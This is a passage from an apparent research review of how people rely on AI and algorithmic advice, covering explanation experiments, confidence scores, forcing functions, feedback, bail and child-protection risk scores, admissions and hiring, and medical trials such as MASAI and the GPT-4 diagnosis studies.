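An explanation is supposed to let people see when the AI's reasoning is bad. To test this, Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that copying it would gain them little. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Each condition of each task had about 100 participants. For the reviews, they earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they could not do by copying the AI, which was right 84% of the time.

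Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually feature-based, highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument based on an expert's.

On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw highlighted words were right 88% of the time, a one-point difference that could be due to chance. Explanations did not clearly improve accuracy on the book reviews or logic questions either. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, it made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, possibly because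 most people could spot those errors anyway.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the opposite answer when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. Yet when a person had written this version's explanations for the beer reviews, 70% of participants said the AI's assistance helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. People's opinion of an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it improves their decisions.

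Other kinds of explanation have the same problem. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The sizes of both effects are very uncertain, and the fall in self-reliance could be anywhere from 1% to about 25%.

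*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found a small benefit from written explanations. Explanations raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points when participants saw only the AI's overall advice, and by 3.8 points when they also saw separate advice for each kind of input. But participants were no better at catching errors, overriding 37.7% of wrong advice with explanations and 40.0% without. The AI was usually right, so the gain could have come from participants being more willing to follow its advice.

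A meta-analysis cited in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found no significant difference in performance between people who received explanations with an AI's advice and people who did not. Because this result is an average, some explanations may still be useful, but an organisation has little reason to assume that adding one will help.

Written explanations may be especially risky. Earlier research cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people tend to believe long, plausible-sounding explanations without checking whether they are accurate or logical. The paper proposes giving people a supporting explanation only when their trust in the AI is low, in the hope of reducing under-reliance without an equal rise in over-reliance.

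People can also check an AI's answer against the underlying evidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on the AI were somewhat more likely to use its explanations and less likely to use the evidence, though these correlations were fairly weak. Reading the evidence may have made people more sceptical, or sceptical people may have been more likely to read it.

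### Making the answer cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that many explanations fail because checking them takes about as much effort as doing the task. If someone has to read a passage to answer a question, reading a long explanation as well doesn't save her much work, so she may reasonably accept the AI's answer without checking it. On this view, an explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier.

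One experiment used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI picked the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could find the error by following the line.

In the first experiment, with 340 people, the drawn route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. They were also more accurate overall in an exploratory analysis, so they did not simply reject more advice, right or wrong.

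Written directions such as "left, up, right" described the same route as the drawing, but people had to trace it themselves. They accepted more wrong answers with these directions than with the drawn route, and about as many as with no explanation. In another experiment, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, but the result is unsurprising because the colour practically marked the AI's answer as wrong.

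People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. The AI was wrong in about one maze out of five, so someone who always found the right exit by checking would earn an average of 10 cents more per maze than someone who accepted every AI answer at the higher rate, but only a fifth of a cent more at the lower one. The maze experiment suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against the reward, although Beck and colleagues' accuracy bonus had no consistent effect on people checking emissions figures.

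A route through a maze is an unusually good explanation because anyone who follows it to an exit without crossing a wall knows that the AI is right. The factors behind a bail score can't prove that a defendant will miss court, however clearly the system displays them. Explanations that let people check the answer seem more promising for tasks such as copying figures from company reports, where a system could show the part of the table it used.

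### Showing how confident the system is

People can use a confidence score to decide which answers to doubt, even without an explanation of the AI's reasoning. For this to work, the score has to be calibrated and vary from answer to answer. An AI that is right 84% of the time could put 84% beside every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use the score to find its errors.

Bansal and colleagues had to correct their AI's confidence scores for the 50 beer reviews because the original scores were poorly calibrated. They then split the reviews into halves by confidence. The AI made one error on the 25 reviews in the more confident half and seven on the 25 in the less confident half.

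Suppose someone follows the AI on the half of the reviews where it is more confident, where it is right 96% of the time, and uses her own judgement on the other half. If she is right on about 82% of that other half, as participants working alone were on average, she will be right on about 89% overall. Participants who saw the AI's answer and confidence score were also right about 89% of the time. They may have used a different strategy, but this one shows that a confidence score can produce a useful gain without an explanation of the answer.

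However, the experiment can't show how much the scores contributed, because no group saw the AI's answer without its confidence score. In the more confident half, the scores also didn't help people find the one error, and might have discouraged them from looking for it.

*Does More Advice Help?* cites studies suggesting that a simple confidence indicator may help people decide when to rely on an AI, but Raees and Papangelis include displays of an AI's uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect. Showing scores may not be enough if people give them too little weight, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did.

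### Making people think before they accept

Another approach is to change the procedure so that people can't accept an answer straight away. Medicine already uses *cognitive forcing functions*, such as checklists and pauses before a diagnosis, to interrupt quick judgements and prompt more careful thought.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three procedures for giving people AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. Some participants answered before seeing its suggestion and could then change their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third group saw it only if they clicked a button. The remaining participants either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately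 or worked without the AI.

The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The first column of figures is worked out from the other two.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40% | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 72% | 8% | 56% |
| One of the three forcing procedures | 67% | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed 48% of its suggestions with a forcing procedure and 64% when they saw the suggestion immediately. But the forcing procedure seems to have reduced the benefit when the AI was right, and overall accuracy barely changed. Even with the forcing procedure, people did much worse on the AI's errors than those who had never seen its suggestions.

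Whether the delay helps depends on which errors matter most. If all errors are equally serious, the experiment gives little reason to make people wait. A 30-second delay on each of 100 scans would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's day, unless she could examine the scan while she waited.

Whether forcing procedures reduce user approval is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. People rated them as more complex than immediate suggestions (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5), but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system were only slightly lower, and these differences could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues base the trade-off partly on correlations between trusting or liking the system more and doing worse when the AI was wrong. Those correlations would also appear if people who trusted the system followed more of its suggestions.

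The procedures also tended to help people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't, though this depended on what was measured. When the AI was wrong, both groups became much better at picking the right ingredient, but only those who enjoy hard thinking clearly became better at choosing both the ingredient and the best replacement.

The three procedures did about equally well, so a designer can't use the experiment to choose among them. Asking for a first judgement has the advantage of recording what the person thought before seeing the advice. Most experiments on appropriate reliance already ask for one. If doing so reduces over-reliance, these experiments may underestimate how much other remedies could help where people normally see the advice immediately.

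More recent work combines forcing with explanations. Raees and Papangelis cite research by de Jong and colleagues (2025) on *partial explanations*, which give people part of the reasoning and leave them to work out the rest. This might keep people from passively accepting a fluent argument. As with a delay, researchers need to check whether people also become more likely to reject good advice.

### Learning from the outcome

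People may need practice to learn when an AI is better than they are. With outcome feedback, they see the right answer after each case and can compare it with their own answer and the AI's. Explanations could then be more useful, because people might notice which kinds of reasoning tend to come before an error.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis. For each of the 370 effect sizes, two researchers independently coded features that might affect learning, such as feedback, practice, the number of cases and when people saw the advice. Participants typically had a single session without practice and judged a median of 30 cases. An AI that is right 80% of the time makes about six errors in 30 cases, which gives people very few examples for learning what its errors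 have in common.

Ten of the papers had conditions with feedback, which supplied 98 of the 370 effect sizes. The table gives Berger and colleagues' estimates of how people with AI compared with whichever of the two did better alone. A positive *g* means the combination did better. Under their statistical model, each range has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| Conditions compared | Without feedback | With feedback |
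|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Feedback was most strongly associated with better results when people also had explanations (estimated difference 0.60, range 0 to 0.94). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can use feedback to learn how reliable the AI is.

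That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the comparison is between experiments that also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. Berger and colleagues found the same pattern after accounting for other study characteristics one at a time, but they could do this only for characteristics that someone had coded.

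In Bansal's experiment, one of the ten with feedback, participants saw the right answer after every question. In every condition, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Those who had feedback but no explanations did just as well as those who had both, so the explanations were not responsible for the gain, and the result does not support combining them with feedback. The researchers had also matched the AI's accuracy to people's, which may have made the gain easier to achieve.

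Other experiments show that feedback doesn't reliably teach people how much to rely on an AI. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checkers stayed overconfident although they saw the right answer after every statement, and many of Dietvorst's participants rejected a model after seeing its errors, even though it was more accurate than they were. Berger and colleagues did find signs of learning in three studies that gave results for each case. Participants agreed more with the better AI over time if they had information that could help them identify it.

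Training could also improve people's own judgement. Raees and Papangelis cite a 2025 study by Buçinca and colleagues on *contrastive explanations*, which explain why the AI chose its answer instead of the one a person would probably have given. Buçinca and colleagues reported that explanations designed around people's likely misconceptions can improve their decision-making skills. More skilled people may be better at spotting an AI's errors, and would also do better when the AI isn't available.

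Researchers could test whether feedback makes explanations useful by randomly assigning people to receive feedback, explanations, both or neither, and then giving them new cases without feedback. A hospital could train its radiologists with feedback on old scans with known diagnoses. A court would find this harder because of selective labels, since it can't observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

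## What happens when courts, agencies, universities and employers adopt an algorithm?

Selective labels are also a problem for researchers who study real decisions. These researchers can rarely choose who sees the algorithm, so they have to use a change in the law, a court rota or a quirk in a computer system, or persuade an agency to run a trial. The comparison this gives them determines what they can learn. They can find out whether a score helps the people who use it by comparing cases with and without the score, but to find out whether those people add anything, they have to compare the people's decisions with the score's own ranking.

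### Judges who overrule a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

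A judge may override the algorithm only because she wants to release more people, or fewer, than the score's designers did. The researchers therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate, much as Kleinberg and colleagues did in New York. Suppose a judge releases 80 of every 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again. If only 12 would have done so had she released the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores, her choices led to two extra cases of misconduct.

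Some of those 80 will be people she detained, so no one can observe what they would have done if released, which is the selective labels problem. The researchers get around this with the court's rota, which assigns defendants from the same shift to judges more or less at random. Some judges release almost everyone below a given score, so the misconduct rate among the people they release is close to what it would be if the whole group were released. The researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate for that group and extend the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeat this for a range of scores to match the judges' different release rates.

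By this method, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been if the court had followed the score at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The 2.4-point figure comes from the working paper, and Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90% and 10% estimates in the 2025 journal version.

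The estimated share of judges who did worse than the algorithm depends heavily on extending that line. Without using the random assignment, and allowing for every possible outcome among detained defendants, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But the line doesn't have to go far, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. When the researchers extended it only to the most lenient judge, and considered the best and worst outcomes for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

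Their claim that 69% of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random is less secure. They estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if the court released everyone. The court released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, so the judges detained people who were safer on average than those they let go. But an error of one percentage point in the 14.7% would change the 9% by about six points, and the estimate could easily be off by one point or more.

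The judges in this city also had little information. They generally decided from the report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes and which the prosecutor almost never attended. The report did include some facts that the score left out, such as details of the charges and any concerns that court staff had noted. A judge who hears from the defence lawyer, as the Dane County judge sometimes does, may have better grounds for an override.

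The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The worse judges gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Judges who had been police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but years of experience made no clear difference.

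### Adding a recommendation, or a score

All the judges in that study had the algorithm's advice, so the results can't show what changed when the court introduced it. A Kentucky law of June 2011 makes it possible to compare decisions before and after judges began receiving new recommendations. Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50% relative to those for high-risk defendants, who did not get the new recommendation. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not been doing, so part of the rise could have come from that information rather than from the recommendation.

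Albright removes this part by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. The size of the jump in judges' decisions at that boundary, before and after the law, indicates how often they had already been using the levels. She uses this to estimate 30–40% for the recommendation by itself.

As a check, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges could learn almost nothing about these people from a risk level, but lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points. She also cites a study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by half after the agency stopped recommending release. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so that study can't separate the effects of the two changes.

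The main weakness of the Kentucky study is that Albright infers the judges' motive from the pattern of their decisions. She has no direct measure of how much blame they expected, with or without a recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac studied a risk score that Virginia introduced for felony sentencing. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports that higher scores led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones, but the hoped-for gains in public safety did not appear. Judges were lenient to young defendants, even those with high scores, and they used the scores less over time. Part of this evidence comes from comparing defendants just above and just below a cut-off, so it is less informative about people with very high or very low scores.

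Leniency to young defendants need not be a forecasting mistake, since a judge may think that a 19-year-old's age makes him less to blame.

The randomised trial in Dane County provides the cleanest comparison from a court. Imai and colleagues found that the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. But the trial involved only one judge, and another might have responded differently, since the judges in the mid-Atlantic city varied so much in skill.

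### A trial in child protection

The strongest field evidence that an algorithm improved people's decisions comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2026, *Better Together?*) ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county with 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to read new reports and decide which families to investigate. They investigated about 30%.

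For a randomly chosen group of families, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home within two years. It was based mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and didn't take the new allegation into account. Teams didn't have to look at the score, but according to their notes, they did in at least 73% of cases.

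Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The researchers also combined six kinds of hospital visit into an index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations. A drop at least this large would appear by chance about 5% of the time, but the researchers had specified only the six separate measures in advance. The trial therefore makes a benefit likely but doesn't establish its size. It is also part of a research programme co-led by Rhema Vaithianathan, whose team built the tool, so an independent replication would be valuable.

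Teams with the score investigated different children, but they didn't investigate more families and were no more likely to investigate children with high scores. Among children the teams didn't investigate, later harm was lower when the team had the score, so those teams were probably overlooking fewer children in danger. Among children they did investigate, the agency found injuries in about 11% of cases with the score, compared with 6% without it.

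A score could help people who didn't follow it, possibly because a child at high risk won't necessarily benefit much from another visit. The agency had already investigated 30% of the highest-scoring children in the year before the report. A team might do more good by visiting a child with a lower score whose circumstances had just worsened.

The score may also have saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, leaving more time to think about the new allegation. When a score was available, their notes were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about 4 points more likely to include words such as "new" or "prior". Almost all the reduction in harm came from complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

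This explanation fits the results, but the trial didn't test it separately. Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any prompt to consider the family's history would have helped, whatever the score. An agency could test this by giving some teams a score and others a short written history.

### Would the score have done better alone?

Grimon and Mills conclude that the workers and the algorithm did better together than either would have done alone. The trial tested only whether workers did better with the algorithm than without it. State law sometimes requires an investigation when the score is low, or rules one out when it is high, so the agency couldn't base its decisions on the score alone.

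The researchers instead took the children in the group without scores and imagined that the agency had investigated the 30% with the highest scores. The table shows how they worked out what would have happened to each child.

| | Score would investigate | Score would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Workers investigated | Actual outcome | Actual outcome, assuming that the visit did not help |
| Workers did not investigate | Actual outcome, minus an assumed benefit from a visit | Actual outcome |

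The researchers assumed that the workers' extra visits did no good, which favours the algorithm because it then loses nothing by skipping them. They tried a range of benefits for visits to the children whom only the score would have picked. Workers with the score did better than the imaginary agency that followed the score alone, unless those visits helped enormously, but the difference was within the margin of error.

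The workers did at least as well as the algorithm despite such a generous assumption in its favor. This is a good sign for the workers, but it is weaker evidence of complementarity than a trial would provide. The score was also designed to predict removal from home, whereas the researchers judged decisions by hospital visits. An algorithm trained to predict injuries might have performed better.

They also considered whether the agency should make investigation compulsory for the highest scores. When teams had no score, children who would have scored 20 but were not investigated went on to experience harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, the figure for equivalent children was only 0.1. A compulsory rule might therefore have helped teams that had no score, but it would have added little once they had one.

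### Smaller effects in other counties

Results from similar tools elsewhere are less impressive. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 reports. The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the algorithm relied too much on the past or lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

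This doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings of Grimon and Mills, who studied teams that also didn't align their decisions with the score. A team that sees a score and then asks more about a child's new stepfather may decide differently without anyone mentioning the score as the reason. Researchers can't detect such an effect from transcripts unless they compare them with transcripts of similar meetings that had no score. The county ran a randomised trial, but according to Grimon and Mills it was too small to detect effects on children's later outcomes, partly because covid disrupted it.

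*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares how decisions changed in morning and afternoon meetings in another county. Because of a technical limitation in the county's computer system, staff could display the score only in the morning meetings. The study uses about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, one for each person in each report.

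When the score was available, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and gave more of the others a less intrusive assessment. The effects were small, faded over time and did not extend to higher-risk reports. The comparison assumes that morning and afternoon decisions would otherwise have changed in the same way, which would be wrong if, say, the mix of staff or reports changed in only one of them. Investigating fewer low-risk reports may spare families distress, but the change in decisions doesn't show whether children were safer.

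De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied how child-protection workers responded when an algorithm showed them a mistaken score. According to Lee and colleagues, the workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score misstated the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is encouraging, because the radiologists and students in the automation-bias experiments often followed wrong advice. But the errors arose in ordinary casework and were not randomly assigned. It is also easier to catch a score that is wrong because of faulty data, which the worker may be able to check, than one that is wrong because the future turned out differently.

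### University admissions and hiring

Lee and colleagues tested whether it matters which of two equally good algorithms an institution chooses. Their experiment covered 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. They trained two models on the same kinds of information from slightly different sets of past applications. Both models predicted an applicant's chance of admission and converted it into a score from 1 to 10. They were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants.

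For each application, the researchers randomly chose which of two models' scores the admissions officers would see. Neither model was known to be inferior, so this avoided the ethical problem of deliberately giving some applicants a worse score. Applicants whose higher score was shown were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted, even when the two scores were far apart.

This is good news for applicants, since a chance difference between models had little effect on their prospects. It is harder to tell whether the officers used the scores well, because they may have weighed each score against the essays and references or almost ignored it. Every application came with a score from one model or the other, so the experiment can't show the effect of having a score.

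Experienced officers may also have learned little from the scores, because the models were trained on past admissions decisions. A high score meant roughly that earlier officers would have liked the applicant. The university mainly wanted the scores to help staff decide which applications to read first and avoid missing strong candidates. Using them this way might save time without changing who gets in.

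When universities use predictions to offer help, staff may have more to add. Lee and colleagues cite an estimate, from a randomised trial of an advising programme at Georgia State University, that advisers plausibly used information outside the algorithm to target about two thirds of their interventions. This doesn't by itself show that the information led to better choices.

The best-known evidence from employers is less favourable to discretion. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) compared hiring managers by how often they overrode an algorithm's recommendations. According to Angelova and colleagues, managers who did so more often made worse hires overall. If those managers had been good at spotting exceptions, their hires should have been better. However, they may also have differed in other ways, such as how attractive their vacancies were to good applicants. The study also compared managers,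 not individual decisions, so some overrides could have been excellent even if frequent overriding led to worse hires on average.

### Overrides and racial disparities

Lee and colleagues cite earlier work by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges were more likely to replace the recommended lenient bail with something harsher for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants. Hell Gate, a New York news site, reports that a study by the Data Collaborative for Justice found a similar pattern in New York City, where judges departed from the tool's recommendations more often for Black and Hispanic people.

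A difference in override rates doesn't prove discrimination, because the judges may have had relevant information that the researchers lacked. But a survey in the mid-Atlantic city makes that explanation less convincing. The judges there who forecast worse than the algorithm said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when setting money bail.

Angelova and colleagues also estimated the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. About a third of the judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm would have produced. Judges who forecast misconduct more accurately also tended to have smaller gaps, so the study found no sign that judges in this court had to give up accuracy to be fairer.

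Child protection workers have sometimes reduced the racial disparities an algorithm would have produced. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Cheng and colleagues of staff who screen calls about children in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated was 9% with staff deciding, but would have been 20% if they had followed the algorithm.

Grimon and Mills found the opposite effect, with an algorithm apparently reducing disparities in the workers' decisions. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the score investigated Black children about 60 percentage points more often than other children. Teams that had the score investigated them at similar rates. Seeing a low score may have led the teams to reconsider an assumption about the family. However, only 170 of the children were Black, and some of the groups in this comparison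 had as few as 23, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

In the trial, health gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were also smaller when teams had the score, but this could be due to chance. An earlier draft reported strong statistical evidence for the smaller gaps, but that result came from a software error.

These findings are compatible because their baselines differ. An agency deciding whether to introduce a score should compare its staff's decisions with and without it. An agency that already has a score and is considering removing staff discretion should compare staff decisions with those the score alone would produce. The results may also differ between groups. Grimon and Mills estimate that the score alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than workers made without it, even though the score helped reduce investigations of low-risk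 Black children.

### Why discretion helps in some places

The obvious explanation is that some judges have useful private information and others don't. Angelova and colleagues tested this by training a new model to predict the judges' release decisions from the information available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, which suggests that they were making good use of information the algorithm lacked. The worse judges did worse than the model of their decisions, much as Goldberg's psychologists had done worse than formulas that copied them. In the survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances.

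This test is indirect because researchers can't record everything a judge notices. It suggests that having private information isn't enough, since judges of both kinds received the same type of report. Grimon and Mills think that leaving the new allegation out of the score may have helped their workers, who knew exactly what they could add. That is plausible, but they had no score that included the allegation for comparison.

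The clarity of the goal could also matter, but none of these studies varied it. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so an override that increases misconduct fails by the court's own standard. To check whether judges might be concentrating on the most harmful offences, Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. In sentencing, judges may legitimately pursue several goals, and in admissions there is no agreed right answer. A clear goal makes bad overrides easier to detect, so discretion could look worse in bail than elsewhere even if bail judges and admissions officers used it equally well.

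Researchers have tested incentives more directly. Albright's comparison shows that a recommendation can change decisions even when it adds little or no information. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied judges facing competitive elections, which bring them more public attention. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior soon returned to normal after the election, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

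The election result fits the idea that judges follow an algorithm to protect themselves. But judges who wanted to look tough might also have detained more high-risk defendants even without a recommendation. Either way, greater public pressure made judges follow the algorithm more without clearly improving the results, so rising compliance in a court isn't evidence of better decisions.

Group discussion is the least tested of the explanations. A team member can question a colleague's weak reason for ignoring a score, but a judge deciding alone has no colleague to do this. In the Colorado trial, having the score reduced some disparities more in larger teams, but team size wasn't randomly assigned, and there was no clear difference in how much harm fell. Teams also made the decisions in Douglas County and in the county with morning and afternoon meetings, where the score seems to have had little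 effect, so discussion can't be enough on its own. To measure its effect, an agency would have to randomly assign reports to individual workers or teams. The agency in the Colorado trial couldn't do this because state law requires it to decide in teams.

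## What do trials of decision support in medicine find?

Grimon and Mills judged the Colorado risk score partly by how many children later went to hospital with injuries. Trials of medical decision support may measure whether doctors diagnose written test cases more accurately, whether clinicians treat real patients differently, or whether those patients end up healthier. Many don't measure health outcomes at all. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. A doctor who diagnoses test cases better with the system may be too busy to open it in her clinic, and a patient who gets a better treatment plan might have recovered anyway.

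### Sorting mammograms by risk

The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study became no more accurate on average when they saw an AI's predictions. MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, gave radiologists an AI's output and also used the AI to decide how many of them would read each mammogram. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. This finds more cancers than a single reading, but many countries are short of breast radiologists.

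In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (2023), by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, the AI, Transpara 1.7.0, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1–9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scans that scored 8 or more, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, after first looking at the scan without them. They were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% for further tests, except for obvious false alarms. A radiologist always made the final decision.

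Lång and colleagues deliberately told radiologists the score. They expected readers to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones, though knowing the score might seem to invite automation bias.

The AI sorted the scans well. Among the first 39,996 women in the AI group, the 7% with a score of 10 accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers found. The 30,464 scans that scored 1–7 contained only six of the cancers, so radiologists read about 5,000 of these scans for each cancer found. Leaving these scans unread would have saved about two thirds of the remaining work, but the trial did not test this.

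The table gives results for all the women in the analysis, who were randomly assigned between April 2021 and December 2022. The figures come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), except for the last row, which comes from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
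| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened than without it. There were 772 false alarms (recalls that did not lead to a cancer diagnosis) with AI and 765 without, so radiologists did not find the extra cancers by recalling women indiscriminately.

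The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. These tend to be more aggressive, and an increase would suggest that single reading was missing dangerous tumours. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), report a rate with AI 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Given the saving in work, the researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The result just rules out an increase that large, but not a smaller one. There were 11 fewer interval cancers with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although Lund University's article has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its title.

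Sensitivity, the share of all these cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. This improvement is hard to interpret because screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would be about 33. Without AI, most of the extra cancers therefore probably wouldn't have been found before the next screening.

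Finding such a cancer early may save a woman's life, or it may lead to treatment for something that would never have harmed her. Later screening rounds should help answer this question, because women whose cancers were found early should have fewer cancers next time. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. About half of the increase in in situ cancers was in high-grade ones, so overdiagnosis is less of a worry than if they had all been low-grade. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's analyses measured deaths from breast cancer.

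MASAI is still unusually good evidence that a hospital can save a lot of work and find more cancers by changing its procedure. It involved one reading centre, one AI system and 16 mostly experienced radiologists, so a clinic with less experienced readers might do worse. Lång and colleagues plan to store the scans and run newer versions of the AI on them. That would show how well a newer version sorts scans, but not how radiologists would respond to it.

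### Doctors using a language model

A language model can comment on a whole case, including the patient's history and the choice of tests. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors an hour to work on up to six written cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders, who did not know which doctors had GPT-4, gave points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

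The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

One possible reason is that the researchers gave the model each complete case with a prompt they had refined, while the doctors had to write their own prompts. The doctors may also have discounted good answers, as people often do with advice. The trial can't separate these explanations. The model's score comes from only three runs through the six cases, and the scoring may have favoured a system that readily lists evidence for and against each diagnosis.

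Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same set of cases and a customised GPT-4, but changed the procedure. Some of the 70 doctors consulted the AI from the start. Others answered first, then pasted their answers into the system, which produced its own assessment and listed where it matched the doctor's and where it differed. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%, compared with 75% for doctors without AI.

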